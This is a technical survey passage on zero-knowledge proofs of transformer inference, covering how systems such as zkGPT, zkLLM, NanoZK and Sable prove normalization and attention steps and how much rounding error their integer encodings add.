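If q is the standard deviation rounded to the nearest integer, the inequality for a rounded square root, multiplied by n³ to remove the fractions, becomes

n³·(2q − 1)² ≤ 4·Σ(n·xᵢ − S)² < n³·(2q + 1)²

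For the row x = (1, 2, 3, 6), n is 4 and S is 12. The values of n·xᵢ − S are −8, −4, 0 and 12, and their squares add up to 224. The variance is 224/64 = 3.5 and its square root is about 1.87, so q should be 2. This value satisfies the relation, since 576 ≤ 896 < 1,600. The relation fails for q = 1 because 896 is not less than 576, and for q = 3 because 896 is less than 1,600.

The paper prints these factors inconsistently. In one place it has n instead of n³ and omits the 4, and in another it divides by n² instead of n³. Either version would give q = 4 for this row. Dividing by n² can be correct if another constant compensates. *MOAI* (2026), a system for running transformers on encrypted data, uses both n² and n³ under the root, each with its own constant in front of the fraction. The output formula in *zkGPT* matches only n³.

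Fusion can also make the result more accurate. The row (0, 0, 0, 1, 4) has mean 1 and variance 2.4. If the circuit rounds the variance first, it gets 2, and the square root of 2 rounds to 1. The square root of 2.4 is about 1.55, which rounds to 2, and the fused relation accepts only 2. Qu and colleagues show that merging two roundings never increases the error, because the merged result is always the integer nearest to the exact value.

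However, the numbers in the relation can be too large for a small field. With n = 768 and a 16-bit q, the right-hand side can reach about 7.8 · 10¹⁸, while a 61-bit field has only about 2.3 · 10¹⁸ elements. A wrong q could then pass the check because the numbers wrap around. Modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, for example, a row with a standard deviation of 1,000 would also pass with q = 35,687, making every output almost 36 times too small. *zkGPT* avoids the problem because it uses a 254-bit field.

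Smaller fields can use an equivalent relation with smaller numbers. Multiplying out the squares shows that Σ(n·xᵢ − S)² equals n·(n·Σxᵢ² − S²), so a factor of n cancels throughout:

n²·(2q − 1)² ≤ 4·(n·Σxᵢ² − S²) < n²·(2q + 1)²

For the row (1, 2, 3, 6), the middle term is 4 · (200 − 144) = 224, which lies between 144 and 400. At width 768, the right-hand side is at most about 10¹⁶, which fits into 61 bits, and the range checks become almost 10 bits shorter. Encrypted inference has a similar size problem. According to *MOAI*, the earlier system NEXUS takes the root of the undivided sum, which grows like n³, so it cannot compute LayerNorm for BERT-base, another language model of width 768.

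### From the root to the outputs

Apart from changes of scale, the remaining step in *zkGPT* computes

outputᵢ = γᵢ·(n·xᵢ − S) / (n·q) + βᵢ

and rounds once, using the inequality for a rounded quotient. With gain 1, bias 0 and output scale 10, the row (1, 2, 3, 6) becomes −10, −5, 0 and 15, which stand for −1, −0.5, 0 and 1.5. The exact values are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The outputs are about 6.5% too small because q rounds 1.87 up to 2. In *zkGPT*, q has the same scale as the inputs, so this error depends on how many integer steps the standard deviation spans. At q = 2,000 it is at most 0.025%.

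Qu and colleagues round the standard deviation in a separate step. Merging the root into the outputs as well would avoid this rounding, but they leave that merge out because it would multiply the arithmetic and the commitments by the width of the row. Each output would contain a root, so the circuit would have to square both sides of the inequality for every entry instead of once per row. Squaring also loses the sign, so the circuit would have to prove separately that each output has the correct sign. Elsewhere, Qu and colleagues rate the merge as marginally beneficial. In the GPT-2 example, it could remove only 32 of the remaining 24,608 roundings.

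### Looking up the reciprocal root

Other systems look up 1/√variance in a table and multiply each entry of the vector by it, much as a softmax circuit can multiply by the reciprocal of a row sum. This also gives the inverse square root its own scale.

Sun and colleagues use two lookups in sequence. The variance is a sum of squares, so its scale is the square of the input scale, and a table of every possible variance would be too long. The circuit first divides the variance by a public factor and range-checks the remainder, as in the ReLU example. It then looks up the reciprocal root of the quotient. At scale 256, a variance of 3.5 is stored as 896. Dividing by 16 gives 56, and the table pairs 56 with 137, which is 1/√3.5 at scale 256. Multiplying the deviations from the mean, −2, −1, 0 and 3, by 137 gives −274, −137, 0 and 411. The last represents 1.605, which is much closer to the exact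 1.604 than the 1.5 in the *zkGPT* example.

Liang and colleagues use the same circuit for LayerNorm and RMSNorm. It has three parts:

1. A sumcheck proves the sum of squares for all rows together.
2. A bit shift brings each sum into the range of the table, with a range check on the bits that it drops. One lookup per row then supplies the reciprocal root.
3. Another sumcheck proves that each output is the product of its input, minus the mean for LayerNorm, and the reciprocal root of its row.

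Their description does not mention the learned gain, which the prover could merge into the next weight matrix.

For LayerNorm, computing the mean takes only one extra evaluation of a polynomial that the proof already uses. For example, the entries 3 and 7 have the polynomial 3 + 4b, which equals 3 at b = 0 and 7 at b = 1. At b = 1/2 it equals 5, their mean. In the field of integers modulo 101, 1/2 is 51, and 3 + 4 · 51 = 207, which is equivalent to 5. The evaluation does not round, so for the entries 3 and 8 it gives 56, the field element for 11/2, rather than an integer near 5.5. Liang and colleagues do not explain how they handle such means. The circuit could avoid the fraction by working with n·xᵢ − S, where n is the number of entries and S is their sum, as *zkGPT* does.

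Wang's *NanoZK* computes the sum of squares in the circuit and approximates the reciprocal square root by linear interpolation between 1,024 stored values. The table covers sums from ε to 64. At width 768, a sum of 64 corresponds to a root mean square of 0.29, so the inputs must be small enough to stay within that range. The paper reports a mean relative error of 0.003% over 100,000 sampled points, with 99% of errors below 0.034%.

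The reciprocal root is much harder to interpolate near zero than the exponential because it rises steeply there. If the 1,024 values were evenly spaced, as they are in *NanoZK*'s exponential table, neighbouring inputs would be about 0.0625 apart. Linear interpolation would then be 4.5% too high halfway between 0.0625 and 0.125. In the lowest interval, with ε = 0.00001, the line would fall from 316 to 4, and its midpoint would be about 28 times the true value. A single sample there would have raised the reported mean error well above 0.003%, so either the stored values are closer together near zero or the samples did not include inputs that small.

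Hao and colleagues avoid this problem by normalizing the variance first, as they do with a divisor, so a small variance keeps about as many significant digits as a large one. Each root takes more work this way, but a row needs only one root and, at GPT-2's width, 768 products. The choice of method therefore has little effect on the total work and mainly affects the range of variances the circuit can handle.

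### What RMSNorm saves

Because RMSNorm has no mean to subtract, its relation for q is shorter:

n·(2q − 1)² ≤ 4·Σxᵢ² < n·(2q + 1)²

For the row (1, 2, 3, 6), the squares add up to 50 and their mean is 12.5, so q is √12.5 rounded to the nearest integer, which is 4. This satisfies the relation, since 196 ≤ 200 < 324. The numbers in this relation are smaller than those for LayerNorm, even in the shortened form, by a factor of about n. At width 768, the right-hand side is at most about 1.3 · 10¹³.

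RMSNorm needs almost as many roundings as LayerNorm. It avoids one rounding per row, that of the mean, but only without fusion. With fusion, both need one root per row and one rounding per entry. In the circuit of Liang and colleagues, RMSNorm avoids the one evaluation for the mean and the subtraction. It therefore does little to reduce the work of a proof, since both have to scale every entry.

Wang's ZK-DeepSeek proves RMSNorm without a table for the root. The prover supplies the average of the squares as an integer quotient with a remainder below n, adds 1, and then supplies the root r, rounded down:

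r² ≤ quotient + 1 < (r + 1)²

For the same row, 50 divided by 4 gives quotient 12 and remainder 2. Adding 1 to the quotient gives 13, so r is 3, while the exact root of 12.5 is 3.54. Rounding r down makes every output too large, here by 18%, although the error shrinks as the integers grow. The system cuts long rows into segments of 112 or 48 entries, adds up the squares of the entries and merges the segment proofs into one proof per row. All segments must use the root of the whole row, so the merged proof must also show that they used the same r.

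### Rows with almost no variance

The constant ε matters most when the entries of a LayerNorm row are equal or nearly equal. It then limits how strongly the layer magnifies small differences, including rounding errors from earlier steps. RMSNorm needs it only for rows close to zero, since a row of equal but large entries has a large root mean square. The systems treat ε differently:

| System | Treatment of ε | Consequence for very small variances |
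|---|---|---|
| *zkGPT* | absent from the printed relations | no valid q if the standard deviation is below half a step |
| *zkLLM* | added to the variance | accuracy depends on the lowest table entries |
| Liang and colleagues | not mentioned | accuracy depends on the lowest table entries |
| *NanoZK* | lower end of the table | sums less than 0.002 apart can look the same |
| ZK-DeepSeek | set to 1 in integer units | root is never below 1 |

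A table handles ε without extra work, because it can store 1/√(v + ε) for each input v, but precision is still lost. If Sun and colleagues' first lookup rounds a variance to 1, the original value was between 0.5 and 1.5, so the correct reciprocal root is between 0.82 and 1.41. In *NanoZK*, the number format for the sum of squares has steps of about 0.002, so a common ε of 0.00001 is lost if the circuit adds it at that precision.

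Setting ε to 1, as in ZK-DeepSeek, guarantees a valid divisor, but the value it represents depends on the input scale. At scale 4,096, it represents 1/4,096², or about 0.00000006, which is much less than the usual ε. A row with a very small root mean square would then get larger outputs than in the original model.

The missing ε in *zkGPT* causes a different failure, in which an honest prover cannot prove a row of equal entries. Such a row has a standard deviation of 0. The fused relation cannot hold for q = 0, because it would require 4·Σ(n·xᵢ − S)² to be both at least n³ and less than n³. For q = 1, it requires a standard deviation of at least 1/2. A cheating prover gains nothing from this, but a customer whose prompt produces such a row gets no proof.

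Adding one constant to the relation fixes this. Let E be ε in integer units. Adding 4·n³·E to the middle term gives the square root of (variance + ε), and a valid q exists for every row as long as E is at least 1. At input scale 4,096, an ε of 0.00001 becomes E = 168, so q is never below 13. Leaving ε out also changes the outputs of rows that remain provable. If the variance is 0.0001, an ε of 0.00001 shrinks every output by almost 5%, and a proof without ε would establish the larger values.

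## How are the steps of an attention layer joined into one proof?

A softmax proof shows that certain attention weights follow from certain scores, but not that those scores came from the layer's queries and keys. A prover could therefore run every step correctly on the wrong input. Proof systems prevent this in two ways. The prover can commit to the values that pass between two steps, so that both checks use the same commitment. Committing takes computation, but it lets the prover run the checks in any order. Alternatively, one check can produce a *claim* that the polynomial of some matrix has a certain value at one random point, and the next check proves that claim. This needs no commitment, but the next check can't start until the claim is ready.

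### One attention head, from output to input

Claims travel backwards, because the verifier knows the model's output and starts there. *Sable* relies on them heavily. For one attention head, Solberg passes them along as follows:

1. **Rescaling.** The matrix product that follows attention leaves a claim about the head's output. The checks for division and rounding turn it into claims about the undivided value product and the row sums.
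2. **Value product.** One sumcheck proves the value product and the row sums together. It leaves claims about the exponentials and the values V.
3. **Softmax.** Lookups pair each exponential with the row maximum minus the score. They leave claims about the exponentials, the maxima and the scores.
4. **Mask.** The mask is public and enters the lookups as a constant, so it needs no claim of its own.
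5. **Scaling.** The exponential table already includes the division by √d. In *zkGPT*, a rounding check for each score does this instead.
6. **Score product.** A sumcheck turns the claim about the scores into claims about the queries and keys, which pass to the steps that produced them.

Sumcheck proves each of the two matrix products at one random point of the result. It sums over the index that the two factors share, which runs over the entries of a query for the scores and over the keys for the value product. This leaves one claim about each factor still to be proved.

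Suppose two tokens have the exponentials (4, 0) and (1, 3), where the 0 comes from the mask, and the values are 5 and 2. Before division by the row sums, the outputs are 20 and 11, which the polynomial 20 − 9a gives at a = 0 and a = 1. The claim to prove is its value at a = 7, which is −43, or 58 modulo 101. The two columns of exponentials have the polynomials 4 − 3a and 3a, which equal 84 and 21 at a = 7. Summing over the keys gives 84 · 5 + 21 · 2 = 462, which is also 58 modulo 101. Sumcheck then replaces the key index with a random number, say 2, which leaves the claims that the exponentials' polynomial is 59 at (7, 2) and that the values' polynomial is 100 at 2. The same sumcheck can cover the row sums, both 4, because they use the same column values: 84 + 21 = 105, which is 4 modulo 101.

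At this stage there are several claims about the exponentials, at different points. Another sumcheck combines them into one claim, which the prover proves by opening the commitment to the exponentials. In *Sable*, the exponentials are the only values the prover commits to once per score. It does not commit to the scores themselves, which enter the proof only through claims about them. In zkAttn, by comparison, the prover commits to 14 values per score.

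Many recent models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, which takes two products with public constants and one rounding per entry. They let several query heads share one set of keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models that Solberg proves, has 40 query heads but 8 sets of keys and values. *Sable* runs one score sumcheck for each set, so a layer needs 8 instead of 40.

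### Constraint fusion

The unoptimized attention layer in Qu and colleagues' *zkGPT* rounds three times per score: after the score product, after dividing by √d, and after dividing each exponential by its row sum. It also rounds each output entry once. For h heads, s tokens and width d, that makes 3hs(s+1)/2 + sd roundings.

Constraint fusion, the technique that shortened LayerNorm, removes two of the three roundings per score. It combines the rescaling of the score product with the division by √d, since both only multiply by known constants. It also moves the division by the row sum behind the value product:

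output = round(C · (e₁·v₁ + … + eₙ·vₙ) / (e₁ + … + eₙ))

Here the e's are the exponentials in one row, the v's are one column of the value matrix, and C is a public constant that adjusts the scale. The circuit now divides once per output entry instead of once per attention weight, and hs(s+1)/2 + sd roundings remain. With the 12 heads and width 768 of the smallest GPT-2, the counts per layer are:

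| Tokens | Before fusion | After fusion | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 43,584 | 30,912 | 29% |
| 1,024 | 19,679,232 | 7,084,032 | 64% |

For short texts, most of the roundings are for the output entries, which fusion doesn't reduce. As the text grows, the scores come to account for most of the roundings, and the saving approaches two thirds.

Dividing later can also be more accurate. The scores 2, 1 and 0 have the exponentials 256, 94 and 35, which add up to 385. Suppose one column of the value matrix is 10, 0 and 60. If the circuit first rounds the attention weights at scale 10, they become 7, 2 and 1, and the output is (70 + 0 + 60)/10 = 13. Dividing at the end gives (2,560 + 0 + 2,100)/385, or 12.1, which rounds to 12. As in LayerNorm, rounding once can't increase the step's own error, because it gives the integer nearest to the exact result. Later steps can still magnify the remaining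 error, or happen to cancel a larger one.

Fusion stops at the exponential, on both its input and output sides. The exponential table lists integers, and a score divided by √d is usually not an integer, so the circuit has to round before the lookup. A table of unrounded dot products would avoid the rounding, but the dot product of two 16-bit vectors of length 64 can have 38 bits, and layers with different scales could no longer share a table. zkAttn does accept unrounded products, but it needs five lookups per score, one for each digit. On the output side, field arithmetic has no formula for the exponential that later steps could use in its place. The prover has to commit to the exponential and prove it with its own lookup, however the circuit uses it afterwards.

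Delaying the division also makes the intermediate numbers larger. They fit easily in the 254-bit field of *zkGPT*, but not in the 31-bit field of *Sable*. Solberg's exponentials go up to 1,024 and the values up to 127, so a sum over 16,384 keys can reach 127 · 2²⁴. That number is p − 1, which is the same as −1 in this field. *Sable* therefore splits the keys into blocks of 4,096, whose sums stay below 2²⁹, and rounds each block's sum before adding the sums together. It still divides only once per output entry.

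### Committed advice and parallel checks

*zkGPT* proves its additions and multiplications with GKR, a protocol named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. GKR arranges the gates of a circuit in layers and runs one sumcheck per layer, from the output back to the input. In a non-interactive proof, the prover derives the verifier's random numbers by hashing all earlier messages, so each sumcheck must finish before the next can start. A transformer has many small steps, and Qu and colleagues found that processor threads spent much of their time waiting for each other.

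Advice removes this dependence. The prover runs the model first, so it has every rounded result before the proof begins, and it commits to all of them as inputs of the circuit. Each rounding check then takes its numbers from the circuit's inputs instead of the previous step, so the checks can be placed side by side. If three checks each occupy four layers of gates, this arrangement reduces the number of sumchecks from twelve to four, each three times as large and easier to divide among threads. Qu and colleagues call this rearrangement *circuit squeeze*. It needs no additional commitments, because the prover already commits to the advice for the range checks. In their GPT-2 test, it cut the time for the layer sumchecks from 20.3 to 5.7 seconds.

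The order of the checks doesn't affect soundness, because the commitments fix every value beforehand. If the prover commits to a wrong score, the rounding check for that score fails, even if every later step is computed correctly from it.

Matrix products need separate treatment because they don't consist of ordinary gates in this system. Qu and colleagues stack the left factors of several products into one three-dimensional array and do the same with the right factors. An extra index selects the product, and one sumcheck proves all the products. This requires the factors to have the same shape, so the prover pads smaller ones with zeros.

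Solberg keeps the sequential order because memory is the tighter limit. Running Qwen2.5-32B on a 16,384-token text produces about 600 billion committed values, too many to store. The prover passes through the model twice and recomputes values as the claims reach them, so it never holds more than one layer's witness in memory.

### Masking and padding

In a language model that generates text, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The causal mask enforces this by giving every later token a weight of exactly zero. The circuit must also handle positions that hold no token, because sumcheck works on dimensions that are powers of two and the prover pads matrices to fit. For example, it pads a matrix of width 768 to 1,024.

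Zeros can safely pad the matrices in a product, since they add nothing to any sum, but padding a row of scores with zeros changes the softmax output because 0 is an ordinary score. If the prover padded the row (2, 1, 0) with another 0, the empty position would receive about 8% of the attention.

Qu and colleagues write constraints in row i only for tokens up to i. Later tokens get no rounding check and no exponential, so the counts contain s(s+1)/2 instead of s². The value product must treat the missing exponentials as zeros, and the circuit can set these zeros as constants because their positions are public.

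Solberg cuts each score matrix into tiles of 128 × 128 entries and drops the tiles that lie entirely above the diagonal. For 4,096 tokens, 528 of 1,024 tiles remain, and together they hold only 3% more entries than the exact triangle. The 32 tiles on the diagonal contain both permitted and forbidden entries. There the circuit looks up

ν · (M − score) + (1 − ν) · x₀

where M is the row maximum, ν is 1 for a permitted entry and 0 for a forbidden one, and x₀ is an input whose exponential rounds to 0. The mask has to replace the whole difference M − score. A forbidden token can have a higher score than every permitted one, which would make the difference negative, and the table has no negative inputs. An honest prover would then have no valid proof.

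In ZK-DeepSeek, Wang fills unused positions with a large negative score so that the circuit can always handle 32 scores at a time, even though the number of scores grows with every generated token. The description of softmax doesn't mention a causal mask, but the same constant could serve as one.

The attention circuit in Wang's *NanoZK* does a lookup for every entry of the square score matrix, and its description doesn't include a mask. Adding a large negative constant to the masked scores would not work, because no exponential in *NanoZK* falls below e⁻⁸. The first token of a 128-token text would still give about 4% of its attention to the 127 tokens after it. The circuit would have to multiply the masked exponentials by a public 0 instead.

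### Certifying a finished text

The mask also makes it possible to prove a whole generated text at once. A language model produces one token at a time and reads all earlier tokens at each step. A circuit that imitated this process would either rerun the model on the growing text, so that its size increased with the square of the text's length, or model a memory of the earlier keys and values. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids both by letting the provider generate the text as usual and then certifying the finished sequence with a proof.

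Solberg uses the same idea in *Sable* and explains why one run of the model is enough. Because of the mask, the result at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so a single run over the finished text produces the same predictions as the original step-by-step generation. For a prompt of 3 tokens and an answer of 4, rerunning the model for each new token would process 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 18 positions. A single run processes 6, since the last token of the answer is never an input, and the results at positions 3 to 6 are the four predictions. Without the mask, the prediction at position 3 could depend on the fourth token, which it is supposed to predict.

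The circuit must also prove that each token of the answer is the one the model would have chosen. When the model always picks the token with the highest output score, *Sable* range-checks the difference between that score and the score of every other token in the roughly 152,000-token vocabulary. Ties go to the token with the smaller index, so only one choice can pass. Solberg adds a check that the answer ends with a stop token or at the maximum length. Without it, a provider could cut answers short to save computation, because any beginning of a valid answer would also be valid.

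The *DeepProve* paper covers the operators of GPT-2 and Gemma 3, an open model from Google. GPT-2 needs LayerNorm and attention with separate keys and values for each head, while Gemma 3 needs RMSNorm, grouped-query attention and position rotation. Lagrange, which develops the system, lists a unified "Einsum" layer among the additions for Gemma 3. Einsum is a notation for sums of products over named indices. It can express an ordinary matrix product, a separate product for each head, or a product in which several query heads use the same keys. Sumcheck applies to all of these sums.

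According to its repository, Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve* works with Llama 2, and its proof runs from the token embeddings to the choice of the next token, using 12-bit numbers. It checks lookups by using GKR to prove that two sums of fractions are equal. *Sable* also uses this method, which adds the fractions in pairs without dividing. For example, 1/11 + 1/13 becomes the pair (24, 143), and the next layer of gates combines that pair with another one. This avoids the commitments to inverses that the prover makes in zkLLM's tlookup.

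### Merging proofs recursively

Wang's ZK-DeepSeek divides the work into many small proofs instead of one large circuit. A recursive proof is a proof that other proofs are valid, so two proofs can be merged into one whose size doesn't grow. For softmax, the merging goes through four levels:

1. Each segment of 32 scores gets its own proof, which also records the segment's share of the row sum.
2. The segment proofs of one head merge into a head proof. A further proof wraps it and checks the total of the recorded shares, because every segment has to divide by the sum of the whole row.
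3. The proofs of all heads merge into a proof for one token's row.
4. The row proofs merge into a proof for the whole softmax step.

The published test has 24 tokens and 128 heads, with one segment for each token in each head, so softmax alone starts with 3,072 segment proofs. DeepSeek-V3's attention layer stores its keys and values in compressed form, which adds several matrix products. Wang splits the layer into 17 components: eleven matrix products, two normalizations, two position rotations, one addition and the softmax. Their proofs merge in the order that data flows through the layer.

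A fingerprint of the matrix that passes between two components links one to the next. The matrix's entries become the coefficients of a polynomial, and the fingerprint is the polynomial's value at a random number z. The circuit computes the fingerprint once for the output of one component and once for the input of the next, and the two must agree. At z = 10, the entries 3 and 5 have the fingerprint 3 + 10 · 5 = 53, but so do the entries 13 and 4. A prover who knew z in advance could choose different matrices with the same fingerprint, so both matrices must be fixed before the prover learns z. Wang specifies that z is random but doesn't describe what fixes the matrices before z is chosen.

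### A chain of layer proofs

*NanoZK* uses a separate proof circuit for each transformer layer and never merges them. The prover publishes a commitment B_ℓ to the vectors that pass from layer ℓ to layer ℓ + 1. The proof for layer ℓ shows that the layer's output matches B_ℓ, and the proof for layer ℓ + 1 shows that the layer's input matches B_ℓ. A prover who fed the next layer different vectors would have to open B_ℓ to two different sets of vectors, which the commitment scheme makes infeasible. Each proof also ties the layer's weights to a public commitment to the whole model.

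The paper emphasizes a different link, a chain of hashes computed with the standard function SHA-256:

c_ℓ = SHA-256(c_{ℓ−1}, B_ℓ, ℓ)

The verifier computes this chain outside the circuits, since a circuit needs about 25,000 constraints for every 64-byte block it hashes. The chain fixes the order of the commitments and condenses them into one final value, but the shared B_ℓ binds neighbouring layers together. In the paper's main text, c_ℓ is a hash of the vectors themselves. No circuit computes that hash, so it could not tie a proof to the vectors, and the appendix adds B_ℓ to do this.

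Once the model has run, the vectors at the layer boundaries are all known, so the layer proofs can run in parallel, much as the checks do in *zkGPT*. Inside a layer, *NanoZK* proves matrix products directly, with one gate per multiplication, instead of using sumcheck. For 128 tokens and one head of width 256, the two attention products take 8.4 million multiplications. Wang measured complete layer proofs only up to width 128, so the figures for GPT-2's width of 768 are projections.

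A verifier can also check only some of the layers, but learns nothing about the rest. The prover must publish all commitments before learning which layers the verifier will pick, or it could cheat in the others. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) builds a system on this kind of sampling. The provider runs its normal floating-point software and uses a hash tree to commit to every matrix that passes between blocks of the computation. The proof then covers a random selection of blocks, each checked against its own committed inputs, so small rounding differences can't build up from block to block. This guarantees less than a proof of every block would. With the default settings, a provider can get just under half of the computational work wrong and still pass.

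## How much error do these encodings add to attention scores?

The checks in an attention layer prove that its integers are exactly those the circuit defines, but these integers only approximate the original model's attention. Error enters both the scores before softmax and the weights after it. Raising a score by a small amount δ multiplies its exponential by e^δ, so an error in a score changes a large or small weight by about the same percentage. Rounding an entry in an exponential table changes the weight by up to half a unit, which hardly matters for a large weight but can reduce a small one to zero.

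In the zkAttn example with the scores 2, 1 and 0, the weights added up to 299 units more than the output scale of 65,536. This surplus has the following sources:

| Source of error | Acts on | Change in the row total |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded scores | each score | 0 |
| Rounded shift | all scores in the row equally | −7 |
| Dropped low digit | each score | +96 |
| Rounded table entries | each weight | +210 |
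| Weights cut to zero | small weights | 0 |

The scores are whole numbers, so rounding leaves them unchanged. Rounding the shift from 9,861.55 to 9,862 lowers every weight by 0.011%. The lowest digit, 6, stands for 6/4,096, so ignoring it raises every weight by 0.15%. No weight in this row is small enough for the circuit to set to zero.

All three weights come out too high, so their absolute errors also add up to 299 units, or 0.0046. This sum is called the row's L1 error. Each entry of the layer's output can change by at most the L1 error times the largest value in its column of V. If the row sum is correct, an L1 error of 0.25 means an eighth of the attention goes to the wrong tokens.

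### Errors in the scores

If each score is off by at most δ, the L1 error after an exact softmax is at most about δ. Wang's *NanoZK* stores scores with 11 fractional bits, so rounding moves each one by at most 0.00024, which is harmless.

In *zkGPT*, all numbers in a layer or tensor share one scale, so a single very large score makes the rounding steps coarser for all of them. *zkGPT* also rescales numbers by a fraction C1/C2 that approximates the exact ratio between two scales, which changes all score differences by the same proportion. If the fraction is 0.001% too large, a difference of 10 becomes 10.0001, and the smaller weight falls by about 0.01% relative to the larger one.

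zkAttn doesn't round the product of a query and a key, but the prover has already rounded the model's weights to multiples of 1/65,536. Suppose the model has width 4,096, the entries of its normalized inputs, queries and keys are all around 1, and the rounding errors are independent. Each entry of a query or key is then off by about 0.0003, and each score by about 0.0004. Ignoring the three lowest digits changes a score by at most 0.000015, even before the division by √d. Those 48 bits make the integer arithmetic exact, but they say almost nothing about the score in the original model.

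### zkLLM's error theorem

Sun and colleagues bound the L1 error of a row by balancing rounding against cutting. Only the middle digits have rounded table entries, while the highest digits can cut a weight to zero. Let x be the shift minus the score, after division by √d, and let u be the cut-off beyond which the circuit sets weights to zero. For a row of n scores, an output scale θ and one middle digit, the argument is as follows:

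1. **Rounding.** A table entry is off by at most half a unit. The smallest entry before the cut-off is about θ·e^−u, so the relative error is at most e^u/(2θ).
2. **Adding up the row.** The exact weights add up to one, so rounding contributes at most e^u/(2θ) to the L1 error.
3. **Cutting.** Each weight beyond the cut-off is at most e^−u, and there are fewer than n of them, so cutting contributes at most n·e^−u.
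4. **Balancing.** A higher cut-off increases the rounding term and reduces the cutting term. Their product is always n/(2θ), so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at e^(2u) = 2nθ. Each term is then √(n/(2θ)), and the total is √(2n/θ).

For 2,048 scores and θ = 2¹⁶, the cut-off is at x = 9.7. The smallest entry before the cut-off is 4, which rounding can change by up to an eighth of its value. Beyond the cut-off, the circuit may remove 2,048 weights of up to 4 units each, or up to an eighth of the total attention. Adding these gives an error bound of 0.25, which falls to about 0.016 at θ = 2²⁴.

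With two middle digits, a weight is the product of two rounded factors. The theorem sets the scales of the two tables so that their smallest entries have the same relative error, e^(u/2)/(2√θ). The two errors add up to e^(u/2)/√θ, while the cutting term is still n·e^−u. The minimum of the sum is 1.5·(2n/θ)^(1/3), and two thirds of it comes from rounding. For n = 2,048 scores, the minimum is 0.60 when θ = 2¹⁶ and 0.094 when θ = 2²⁴. The theorem as printed gives the rate of growth but not the constants.

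Fewer middle digits give a better bound but require longer tables. The bound doesn't depend on how the range is divided among the middle digits, so a designer can give them tables of equal length.

These formulas omit three smaller terms:

- Ignoring the lowest digits adds at most e^b − 1, where b is the range of x that they cover.
- Rounding the shift adds at most e^r − 1, where r is half a step of x. The printed proof derives this term but loses it in the last line, where only a factor e^r on the other errors remains. At the published input scale of 2⁶⁴, r is below 10⁻¹⁹, so the omission has no practical effect. At a scale of 4,096, r would be 0.00012.
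- With two middle digits, the product of the two rounding errors adds about 0.04 at θ = 2¹⁶ and much less at larger scales.

### A tighter count

The theorem's bound is loose because it applies the relative error of the smallest table entry to every weight, and large weights have far smaller relative errors. With one middle digit, adding up absolute errors is simpler. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a unit, or 1/(2θ), so the rounding error for a row of n weights is at most n/(2θ). This bound includes weights that round to zero, provided the table continues until its entries round to zero.

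| Output scale θ | Theorem, one middle digit | Theorem, two middle digits | Absolute count, one middle digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.016 |
| 2²⁴ | 0.016 | 0.094 | 0.00006 |
| 2³² | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.0000002 |

All entries are for 2,048 scores. At θ = 2¹⁶, extending the end of the table from x = 9.7 to x = 11.8 is enough to achieve the smaller bound. The theorem's cut-off minimizes the theorem's estimate but discards weights of 1 to 4 units that the table could have represented.

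### The reported error of 0.01

Sun and colleagues report a total L1 error of about 0.01 in their experiments, but their paper doesn't state the value of θ used. The instructions for their released code give a default scale of 2¹⁶ for the model's weights and warn that other values are untested, but don't mention an output scale for softmax.

The theorem doesn't give the missing number either. The experiments use two middle digits and no separate cut-off, and the digits cover raw score differences up to 65,536. For vectors of length 128, that corresponds to u = 5,793, which makes e^(u/2) more than 10^1,257. The bound is therefore useless at these settings, although the paper says its error tolerances were chosen according to this analysis.

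An absolute count gives a usable estimate. The lower of the two middle digits covers less than one unit of the raw score and changes a weight by only about 8%, so its table can have a small scale, θ₁. The upper digit's table gets the rest, θ₂ = θ/θ₁. The L1 error is then at most about

1/(2θ₁) + n/(2θ₂)

With the best split, the worst-case error is about 0.19 for θ = 2¹⁶ and 0.012 for θ = 2²⁴. An error of 0.01 is therefore consistent with an output scale near 2²⁴. It could also be a typical error at a smaller scale, since many rounding errors are well below half a unit.

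Sun and colleagues compare the 0.01 error with the rounding error of half-precision floating-point numbers, which many language models use. The comparison is fair for scores, because half precision keeps only 11 significant bits. A score between 16 and 32 can therefore be off by 0.008, which can cause an L1 error of about the same size. But the comparison is too generous for weights, because rounding a finished row of weights to half precision adds only about 0.0005.

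### Perplexity of whole models

The usual accuracy test measures perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token of a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Sun and colleagues measured it on C4, a collection of web text, with 2,048 tokens per sample:

| Model | Original | Integer version | Increase |
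|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 26.56 | 26.65 | 0.34% |
| OPT-350M | 22.59 | 22.66 | 0.31% |
| OPT-1.3B | 16.07 | 16.12 | 0.31% |
| OPT-2.7B | 14.34 | 14.37 | 0.21% |
| OPT-6.7B | 12.71 | 12.73 | 0.16% |
| OPT-13B | 12.06 | 12.07 | 0.08% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7.036 | 7.049 | 0.18% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 6.520 | 6.528 | 0.12% |

The loss is small in every case and seems to shrink with model size. The last OPT increase, 0.01, is uncertain because it is the difference between two numbers rounded to two decimals, so the true increase could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02.

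*zkGPT* reports that GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rises from 29.3 to 29.5, or about 0.7%. Rounding in the reported figures means the increase could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1%. Qu and colleagues say that constraint fusion preserves the original precision, so this loss should come from the 16-bit integers and not from the merged rounding steps.

Wang's *NanoZK* reports the smallest change in perplexity, less than 0.01% for every combination of model and text tested. GPT-2-small's perplexity on WikiText-2 stays at 29.41. The paper counts six combinations but gives two different lists. The main text names three models (GPT-2, GPT-2-Medium and TinyLLaMA) on two datasets, with sequences of 128 tokens. The appendix leaves out TinyLLaMA and adds a toy model trained on Shakespeare and a single layer of LLaMA-7B, for which it gives no perplexity.

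Wang mistakenly attributes *NanoZK*'s advantage over *zkLLM* to larger tables, claiming that they have 256 times as many entries as zkLLM's, which Wang describes as 8-bit. zkLLM's tables have 65,536 entries each, and NanoZK's exponential table has only 1,024. The perplexities also aren't directly comparable, because the two papers tested different models on different lengths of text.

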